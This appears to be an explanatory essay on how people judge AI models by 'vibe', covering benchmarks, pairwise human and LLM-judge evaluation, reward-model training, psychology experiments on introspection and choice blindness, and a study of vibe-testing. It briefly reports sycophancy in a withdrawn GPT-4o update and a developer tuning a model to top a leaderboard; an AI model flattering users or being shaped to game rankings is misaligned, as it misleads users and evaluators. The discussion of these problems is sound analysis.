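# Judging AI models by their vibe: qualities users notice but cannot easily specify, and attempts to measure them

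## What people mean by a model's vibe, and how model quality is usually measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Users often speak of a model's vibe, meaning a quality of its outputs, such as tone or fit to the user's way of working, that they notice more easily than they can define. Researchers and developers also measure models formally, using methods that range from exam-like tests to experiments on live users. Users' impressions sometimes disagree with formal results, and either can turn out to be right. The disagreement matters in practice because people choose products partly by impression and developers train models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

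*GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published in March by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compares replies from an older and a newer version of the company's most-used model. One user had asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The older version, GPT-5.2 Instant, began by telling the user that they were "not broken", then blamed a skewed gender ratio, demanding careers, people who expect to move away, tiresome dating apps and high standards. GPT-5.3 Instant gave nearly the same list. The two answers would score about the same for accuracy, but many readers will wince at the older one's opening.

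It is harder to say why they wince. OpenAI says the newer answer gets to the point without the needless reassurance. But GPT-5.3 reassures the user too. It opens by remarking that people who struggle with dating there usually have nothing wrong with them, and it returns to the theme twice. Its answer is also longer, with nine numbered reasons against six. Perhaps readers wince because GPT-5.2 assumes the user is hurt, though the user never said so, while GPT-5.3 starts by talking about people in general. That explanation seems closer, though a reader who found the older reply kind is not mistaken. TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'* tested both versions with the same prompts and still found the newer one's tone grating.

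Professional writers also have trouble specifying these qualities. Sloan (2026), in *Fable is very good*, described Anthropic's model Fable in terms of mass, nimbleness and grace, and then compared it to the starship Enterprise. The programmer Ball (2026), in *Joy & Curiosity #99*, wrote that neither benchmark numbers nor the usual benchmark vocabulary captured what had changed in that autumn's models, and used the image of a goose that lays golden eggs instead.

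### Style, fit and suspicion

"Vibe" often means a style that someone could describe with a little effort. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines a vibe as an axis along which two texts can differ and which people can perceive, such as from formal to friendly. Developers document such differences. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra in its guides as more concise and direct by default than earlier models, and warns that GPT-6 Astra tends towards lists and tables. Tables are easy to count, and an instruction in the prompt will remove most of them.

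The word can also mean how well a model fits one person's needs, which can't be measured by counting formatting features such as tables. A beginner learning to program may want each line explained, while an engineer with a deadline wants code to paste in and no commentary. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied vibe-testing, in which people try models on their own prompts and judge the answers by their own criteria. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, they point out that two people with similar criteria can still weigh or interpret them differently, and so prefer different answers even when both are correct. The same person may also want different things on different days. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said that preferences about chat style vary from one conversation to the next.

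A model's vibe can also mean a suspicion that something is wrong with it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the company released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update days after releasing it because of sycophancy, a fault the testers had not named. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that it can be hard to identify what is off about an odd model, and that relying on such judgements feels risky.

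These meanings call for different evidence. Checking a claim about style requires only a careful reading of the texts. A claim about fit applies to a particular person and task, so another user's disagreement does not refute it. A suspicion that the model has a fault, however, is a guess about a fact, so the tester can be wrong.

The term came to AI evaluation from slang. Dunlap and colleagues open their paper with Urban Dictionary's entry for "vibe check", a process by which a group subjectively assesses a person, place or thing. In July 2024 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) reposted a passage in which the journalist Benj Edwards suggested "vibemarking" as a name for measuring the subjective experience of a chatbot, as public leaderboards do when visitors vote between two answers. By May 2025 OpenAI was using "vibe checks" as an informal name for the hours its experts spend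 talking to a model before launch. Every, which publishes a newsletter about AI, titles its product reviews "Vibe Check", including its September 2026 verdict on GPT-6 Astra, *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. The language newsletter etymology, in *are we vibing too much?*, suggests that the word suits systems whose workings people cannot follow and must approach by intuition. This conjecture about culture matches how reviewers talk.

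### How developers and researchers measure models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its main strength is that anyone can rerun it. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, lists the weaknesses of benchmarks in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*. Many are public, so their answers can leak into the text developers use to train models. Some answer keys contain errors. Nobody knows whether improving from 84% to 85% is as hard as improving from 40% to 41%. It is also unclear what a model demonstrates by picking the cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* from ten options, as one popular test requires. Mollick still thinks that benchmarks taken together track some real underlying ability. The more serious complaint is that the robust tests concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, while few cover writing, business advice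 or empathy. OpenAI similarly admits that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

Evaluators usually ask people to judge those qualities. In *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, Haldar says that a developer who reads a few outputs and forms an opinion is doing a vibe check, and that a human evaluation is the same thing done by many people. Both do rely on human judgement, but the comparison leaves out how much the conditions can differ. In GDPval, an OpenAI study that One Useful Thing considers a good example, experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote realistic projects that would take a specialist four to seven hours. AI models and other experts carried out the projects, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing which came from a machine, spending more than an hour on each question. The graders still used their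 judgement, but they could not be swayed by the model's name and had time to find mistakes.

People use rating scales differently, so two people who think equally well of an answer may give it different scores out of ten. Many evaluations therefore use pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The share of comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models. LLM judges are cheap, but among other biases, they often favour an answer because of the order in which the two are shown. Dunlap and colleagues guard against this by running each comparison twice with the order swapped and recording a tie if the verdict changes.

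Companies can also run A/B tests on the public, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the developer compares how the two groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Unlike benchmarks, these tests capture users' reactions in real conditions, but a thumbs-up on bad advice counts in favour of the version that gave it.

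Whenever judges are involved, it matters whether they agree, and raw agreement misleads because two people guessing at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each decide which of two answers is friendlier, for 100 pairs. Both pick answer A in 50 pairs and both pick B in 20, so they agree 70% of the time. One judge picks A in 60 pairs and the other in 70. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree on A in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and on B in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, or 54% in all. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), about 0.35. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Dunlap and colleagues discard any vibe on which their judges score below 0.2, a lenient threshold. A high kappa shows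 the judges perceive the same thing, though they may share a bias, while a low one may mean the quality is vague or the judges want different things.

### How preferences enter training

Developers also use judgements like these to train models. They start with a model that has learned from a very large collection of writing how to continue text, and train it further on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, usually without having to explain the choice.

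From those choices the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r. In the common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

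In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many repetitions, this moves the model towards whatever the raters tended to pick. If they slightly preferred warm openings, the model starts to use more of them, even though nobody wrote a rule about warmth. Companies combine several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among its signals, and says that their weighting shapes the resulting model.

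Users' impressions also influence the product more directly, through complaints. In *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (Daring Fireball, 2025), the technology writer John Gruber interprets GPT-5.1's warmer default tone as a response to users who were upset with GPT-5, which was technically superior to its predecessors but which they found less engaging.

### Perceived and actual quality

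Perceived quality is how good an answer seems to the person judging it, while actual quality is how well the answer serves its purpose, as checked by something other than that person's impression. Another of OpenAI's published pairs shows the difference. A user asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant replied with a confident, well-organised essay on Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which belonged to the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's move to the Los Angeles Dodgers. A reader who doesn't follow baseball could easily have admired the Soto essay, but the date of the contract shows that it doesn't answer the question. OpenAI's commentary also describes this difference as an impression, saying that the older answer "feels staler", although its main fault is that it is about the wrong year.

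Some requests have no such date to look up. OpenAI also asked both models for a short, moving poem about a Philadelphia mailman's last round. In the GPT-5.2 poem, the man's hands tremble "from the tenderness of leaving". The GPT-5.3 poem ends with the lid of a mailbox closing. OpenAI prefers the newer poem because it builds feeling from observed detail and does not explain it. Many writing teachers would agree, but the older poem still fulfills the request for a reader who is moved by it. Because the poem was meant to move the reader, its perceived and actual quality are nearly the same for that person. Other readers, or the same reader a week later, can provide a partial check.

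Much everyday writing can be judged partly on fact and partly on taste. One Useful Thing describes asking several models for a paragraph about a person with 47 words left to speak in their life. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep count, which a reader can check, but whether GPT-5's elaborate metaphors suit the scene is a matter of taste.

The gap between seeming good and being good matters more once developers try to make models seem good. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In remarks that Willison reproduced, Meta said its team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick to rank near the top of a public leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Meta considered a great model, ranked well below. The law applies to impressions as well as benchmarks. A pleasant tone may be decent evidence of a careful answer,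 but much weaker evidence if developers trained the model to be pleasant.

### Impressions when the scores are close

Expert reviewers still rely on impressions, and they say so most openly when benchmark scores are close. In March 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects reactions to each major release, wrote in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* that benchmarks had never been less useful for telling which model was best. He said that benchmarks give a general picture of the field, but that to choose among the leading models, people have to use the models, read other people's reports and "form a gestalt", even though the reports will contradict each other.

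thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that in November 2026 the leading models tied at 62 on one widely cited index when Claude Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest effort setting. Fable led only at its maximum setting. Users, however, disagreed sharply about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Every, whose team of 30 tries new models on its own work, reported that nobody there loved it and called it a step back for writing. One user quoted in the same piece called it by far the smartest model they had used, and another said it had finished a mathematics project after they had spent two months working with a rival model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

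These reports are weak evidence in some respects, because the reviewers knew which model they were using and people with strong feelings are the most likely to post. But the split partly reflects the kind of work people were doing. Much of the praise came from people with hard technical problems, while Every's complaints concerned writing, design and software that the model left unfinished, so both groups may be right about their own work. On easier tasks, users may have little besides style to judge by. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi expected no appreciable difference between Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, apart from which model's style a person prefers.

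## Psychological experiments on judging without being able to say why

Psychologists were studying why people struggle to explain their preferences long before people began judging chatbots. They usually control what might influence a judgement, then ask people what influenced it. The classic experiments used stockings, jam and photographs, so applying their results to AI answers requires some inference.

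### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgements, and that when asked for their reasons, they work out what would plausibly have influenced them. In the paper's best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

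People also credit influences that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. This task resembles judging an AI answer more than choosing stockings does, because the readers were trying to say which part of a text had affected them.

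Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's explanations can be right. They describe an experiment in which women read a job applicant's file and judged her. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers then said how much each detail had influenced them. For judgements of intelligence, the average reported effects had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For how much they liked her, it was −0.31. People who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such details would affect someone, were about as accurate as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common knowledge, such as the fact that good grades make a person seem clever.

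If AI users do the same, they should be right about obvious influences on their judgments, such as a factual mistake they spotted, and less reliable about the effect of an answer's layout. This is an inference from the applicant study, which did not test judgments of AI answers.

The research has had critics from the start. Psychologists who reanalysed the applicant data found evidence that readers did have some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) suggests that position may not have caused the choices at all. People may have looked along the row from left to right and switched to each new pair that seemed as good as the last, so the way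 they compared the stockings would have led them to the right-most pair.

A philosopher commenting on that review added that identical stockings gave people no real reason to report, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. On this view, the experiment cannot show whether people are able to report real reasons when they have them. The objection is a good one when one AI answer is plainly better than another, but a user choosing between two nearly equal answers is in much the same position as the people choosing between stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe, with the causes of that process. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that evidence for unconscious influence depends on how well researchers measure awareness, but thought that Newell and Shanks had understated that evidence.

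The best evidence that people can explain their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, using a table that listed nine attributes of each option. The researchers estimated from the choices how much weight each person had given to each attribute, then compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when they were excluded. Observers who saw another person's choices, and could earn a bonus for accuracy, guessed the weights less well than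 that person reported them, so common knowledge cannot explain all of the accuracy.

Morris and colleagues warn that most real choices are not laid out in tables, and AI answers aren't either. A user has to notice that an answer is condescending before they can report how much this mattered. The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which few people do while using a chatbot.

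### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Asking people to explain a judgement may change it. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Expert tasters had ranked the five 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of experiments. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

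Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can direct people's attention to the wrong criteria. A student might write about how chunky a jam is because chunkiness is easy to describe, and then base the rating on that. In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses. Some listed reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Rating every attribute seemed to make the courses look more alike. An evaluator who fills in a rubric, a written list of criteria, before giving an overall verdict on an AI answer does something similar, but a study of course choices can't establish whether the verdict would suffer.

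The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which draws on a later book by Newell and Shanks, gives several grounds for doubting the usual conclusion from the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they wrote, so they did know what they were judging by, even if the experts judged by something else. They may also have made their ratings match their reasons because they expected someone to check. But in the procedure that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel demonstrate, the experimenter discards the written reasons and a colleague collects the ratings, which should weaken that motive. Most students also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed them up. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam straight after tasting it and agreed with the experts more closely, but that is too few people to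 be conclusive.

A student also has no obvious reason to agree with experts about jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that when reflection changes someone's attitude, the new one may be better informed. They had students choose a poster to take home. Those who first had to explain their feelings about the posters chose differently from the others and were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. This test suits matters of taste better because it compares people's choices with their own later opinions. It is probably also the better guide to choosing a chatbot, since users will have to live with its style.

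Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that people decide best when they don't think at all. In an early study described by The MIT Press Reader, 60% of people who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best of four fictional cars, compared with 25% of those who spent that time thinking about the cars. But in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whatever they did beforehand. This is strong evidence against the idea that distraction improves decisions, but it does not refute the jam study, which tested whether stating reasons makes judgements worse.

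### Explaining a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Counting every later sign of detection, they noticed at most 26%.

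Some people who chose one face and were then secretly handed a picture of another explained their choice without noticing the swap. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some people praised features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) also found choice blindness for the taste of jam and the smell of tea.

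Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice when their choice is swapped but keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped the picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but correctly identified 84% after the researchers explained the trick. The ten who had never objected still identified nearly seven of their eight swaps on average, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures they did not object to.

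The result was less clear with photographs of faces. In a second experiment, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, so some of the original blindness may have been real.

The study weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it also shows that they readily produce reasons. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had justified pictures they had not picked. A paid rater comparing two AI answers might also supply a reason because the form requires one for every preference. That is a guess about raters, though the social pressure is similar.

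### Halos, easy reading and preferences made on the spot

An overall impression of a person can change what people think of that person's particular qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these qualities attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected their opinion of his accent, and said that the accent had made them dislike him.

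A user who finds a chatbot's tone grating may similarly judge its facts more harshly, then blame the facts for the bad impression. The teacher study makes this plausible but can't show how often it happens.

Processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in, also affects their judgments. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research on fluency as one reason people may reward features of AI answers that they never list among their priorities. Language models write smooth, orderly prose whether or not they have the facts right, so smoothness is weak evidence of accuracy. It can still be a merit in instructions that someone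 has to follow.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind, so there may be no earlier preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this argument to ratings of AI answers and review the evidence for it. People may choose option A over option B, then give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate, though the two are equivalent. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that in choice blindness experiments, people can come to like a rejected option more after an experimenter presents it as their choice.

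If preferences between AI answers work this way, a pairwise comparison and a score out of ten could favour different models without either being wrong. But Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They say a preference is more likely to be genuine if it stays the same over time and when the wording changes, and if it predicts what the person actually chooses.

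### The lens model applied to an AI answer

The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work, describes how people judge a quality they cannot observe directly. They infer it from cues they can observe, as a buyer might infer the condition of a used car from its paint and the sound of its engine. The judgement will be accurate if the cues indicate the quality and the judge weights each cue by how well it does so.

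GPT-5.2 Instant's essay on Juan Soto, which described a signing from the wrong year, is an example. The hidden quality was whether the essay answered the question correctly. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could judge only by the tone, the organisation and a famous name, which all made a good impression but didn't show whether the answer was correct. A fan would have recognised the date as the cue that mattered, perhaps so quickly that the essay simply felt stale.

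Researchers can put numbers on this. They have a person judge many answers, check the quality of each answer separately, and list cues that might matter, such as length and the number of dates. They then fit two formulas to the cues, one to predict quality and the other to predict the person's judgements. The person's accuracy, meaning the correlation between their judgements and actual quality, is:

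accuracy = G × Q × J + C × √(1 − Q²) × √(1 − J²)

Q is how well the listed cues predict quality, and J is how well they predict the judgements. G is how closely the two formulas' predictions agree, so it is high when the person weights the cues much as the formula for quality does. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. A positive C suggests that the person has picked up on something related to quality that the formulas miss.

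Suppose that Q is 0.6, J is 0.8, G is 0.5 and C is 0.25. The first half of the sum is 0.24 and the second is 0.12, which gives an accuracy of 0.36. A third of this person's accuracy comes from things the listed cues don't capture. But a formula that weighted the listed cues correctly would be more accurate, at 0.6, because the person relies too much on the wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues summarise earlier work on the lens model as showing that people have real but partial insight into how much weight they give different cues. They then test people's self-knowledge using ratings of AI answers.

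### Formulas compared with overall impressions

Psychologists have spent decades comparing experts' overall impressions with simple formulas. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, including studies of success in training and parole violations. In nearly all of them, the formula predicted outcomes at least as well as the expert.

Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a very crude formula could predict better than human judges. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining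 it.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly agree. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found a larger gap in hiring. Formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' overall judgements.

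These results don't necessarily contradict the jam study, where explicit reasons did harm, because the students made up their criteria on the spot and could weight them however they liked. A formula applies the same criteria in the same way every time, and researchers had chosen criteria with some bearing on the outcome. A rubric for AI answers could share these advantages if someone has checked that its items predict a result that matters, such as whether a program works. Without that check, it may be closer to the students' notes on jam. For a poem meant to move one reader, it isn't obvious what outcome a formula should predict.

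Meehl also recognised that an expert may know something decisive that the formula leaves out. A formula might correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema most weeks, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The OpenAI testers who felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off may have been in a similar position. However, people too often override good formulas because of details that turn out not to matter.

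### From jam and faces to AI answers

The experiments support taking impressions seriously as evidence, since impressions can carry information that people leave out of their reasons. The students who rated jam without analysing it agreed fairly well with experts. In a study by Nalini Ambady, described in The MIT Press Reader, people watched 10-second clips of 13 college teachers and rated them on traits such as enthusiasm. Their ratings correlated above 0.70 with the verdicts of students who had taken a whole term's classes. Those students' verdicts were impressions too, however, so a charming but ineffective teacher could have done well on both. Impressions also respond to things that should not matter, such as the colour of the lettering or a disagreeable manner that makes an accent seem irritating.

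People reading AI answers are probably open to the same influences, but it is much less certain that the effects are the same size. A programmer who uses a model every day finds out whether its code runs and may learn which cues to trust, while the students had one session with the jams and no feedback.

The idea that writing down reasons makes people worse at judging AI answers is even more speculative. Someone who has to justify a preference may reread both answers and find an error they had missed, which has no real equivalent in tasting jam. Choice blindness experiments are even less like rating AI answers, because they involve secretly swapping what people picked, which chatbots do not do. But they do give developers a reason to treat a rater's explanation as a hypothesis. If a rater says they preferred an answer for its warmth, a developer can remove the warmth, leave the rest alone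 and see whether people still choose it.

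## Surveys and observation of how people test models

Experiments with jam and photographs don't show how people judge a new AI model. Researchers have begun to study this by asking people, reading the comparisons they publish and watching them grade outputs. These methods can show what people do and what they say they care about, but not whether their verdicts on a model are right. That requires checking the model's answers separately, which most of these studies didn't do.

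### What 51 users said

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited through social media sites such as X and Reddit, for the April 2026 study that defined vibe-testing. They were far from typical users. Almost half called themselves AI experts, nearly all the rest had some other technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day, mostly for coding. About 82% said they had vibe-tested a model.

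The most common method, used by 73% of those who answered the question, was to try tasks from their own workflow. Sixty-five percent compared the outputs of different models, and 49% checked the tone or personality. About 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handled them, and 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed.

When the researchers asked what mattered most in an answer, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity, 41% fit with their workflow and 33% tone. So these users mostly describe vibe-testing as a way to check whether a model gets their own tasks right.

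Respondents gave a different order for what benchmarks fail to measure: fit with their workflow (61%), style (41%), handling of ambiguity (34%) and consistency (32%). Itzhak and colleagues point out that people test for much the same things themselves. The match is less persuasive because the survey opened by defining vibe-testing, with usefulness for one's workflow, clarity, tone and handling of ambiguity as examples. Respondents had just read that list when they saw similar options in the questions.

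Most respondents (86%) had come across a model that felt much better or worse than its scores suggested, but one such model in perhaps years of daily use was enough to answer yes. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how closely their impressions generally matched published results, half chose 5 or 6, and nobody chose 1 or 7. The survey doesn't show whether the impression or the scores were right when they disagreed. A respondent may have found a weakness that the benchmarks missed, or may have tried a good model on a few prompts that it happened to handle badly.

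### What people vary and what they notice

People don't always do what they report in surveys, so the team also collected 40 published comparisons: 20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and give a judgement in words. Two language models, which the team chose by vibe-testing according to a footnote, picked out the passages in which someone tried a model on a task and judged the result. The researchers checked the selections, grouped similar criteria under shared labels until they had a fixed list, and then used the list to relabel every passage.

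The searches included phrases such as "feels" and "works better for me", so the collection can't show how common that language is. It is more useful for finding out what people mean by it.

Itzhak and colleagues divide their list in two. Input dimensions describe the test that someone sets. People vary the type of task, its complexity, its real-world setting, the role or audience they mention, how much they leave unsaid, how strict the constraints are, and whether they supply material such as a document or existing code. Output dimensions describe how people judge the answer:

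| Output dimension | What the tester wants to know |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the answer do what the task requires? |
| Clarity | Is it readable and well organised? |
| Cognitive load | How much effort does it take to absorb? |
| Style and tone | Does it suit the person and the occasion? |
| Workflow fit | Can I use it in my work without much extra effort? |
| Friction | Does the model resist or ignore what I ask? |
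| Ambiguity handling | Does it make sensible assumptions or ask good questions? |
| Reliability | Do I get similar quality if I run it again? |
| Trustworthiness | Does it avoid risky advice and needless refusals? |
| Anthropomorphism | Does it seem human or robotic? |

The researchers count an eleventh, the way people set up a comparison, although that describes the tester's method and not the answer.

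They illustrate the scheme with a Tom's Guide review whose test was to explain an idea to non-technical readers in terms of cooking. The cooking and the audience are choices about input. For output, they assign the reviewer's phrase "highly intuitive" to clarity, "detailed, methodical" to tone, and "familiar and accessible" to workflow fit. The labels make vague remarks easier to discuss, but they still depend on interpretation, and another reader might well have put "familiar and accessible" under clarity.

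Separating input from output also helps explain some disagreements about models, because two reviewers with the same tastes may reach different verdicts if they set different tests.

### Turning a vibe test into a procedure

Itzhak and colleagues then built software to imitate how a particular kind of user would vibe-test a model. A language model turns a short description of the user into a profile. One of the four users they invented was a statistics undergraduate who knows little Python and wants clear, well-explained code. This user's profile gives each quality a weight from 1 to 5: 5 for clarity and seeming human, 4 for awareness of the context and suitability for a beginner, 2 for workflow fit, and 1 for tone and cognitive load.

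Next, a language model rewrites benchmark problems as this user might phrase them. One original is an 18-word request for a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit. The beginner's version is about ten times as long. It mentions the statistics course and includes requests for an explanation before each block of code, a recap, and a few small experiments to try afterwards.

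Two models then answer, and the software runs their code against the benchmark's tests. If only one model's code passes, that model wins. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the answers on each quality from the beginner's point of view, seeing them in both orders. The software then combines the verdicts using the weights. Suppose answer A wins on clarity and on seeming human, while answer B wins on everything else. If the software adds up the weights, A gets 10 and B gets 12, so B wins.

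The table below gives the win rate of GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on 100 problems. As a control, the neutral paraphrases change the wording without adding anything about the user.

| Invented user | Original prompts | Personalised prompts | Neutral paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
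| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every comparison to winning about three in four. Rewording alone made almost no difference. The researchers read some of the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to answer the bare problems with a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. The judges preferred the long explanations when judging from the beginner's perspective and the concise answers when judging from the advanced developer's. When the prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 gave them too.

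The simulated beginner's preference had little to do with whether the code worked. On the original prompts, both models passed the tests for about 94% of the problems, which makes them nearly equal on the benchmark, but the simulated beginner had a strong preference that depended on how the question was worded. Beginners who type a bare question could reasonably choose a different model from those who spell out what they want, though few real beginners would write 180 words to ask for one function.

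Longer prompts don't seem to explain the whole shift. Adding one to three words, such as asking for a "simple" function, raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner to 0.16. Giving every quality equal weight made little difference, and the win rate on the personalised prompts was 0.73. This is reassuring because a weight of 1 for cognitive load is an odd choice for someone new to programming.

The size of the effect is less certain. When a different model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 no longer served as a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate on the beginner's prompts fell from 0.77 to 0.40. That was still far better than on the original prompts, but GPT-5.1 now lost more often than it won. Itzhak and colleagues suspect the change of judges, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a judge unconnected with either contestant gave GPT-5.1 a rate of 0.72 on the first set of rewrites.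 How the rewriting model portrays a beginner probably matters too.

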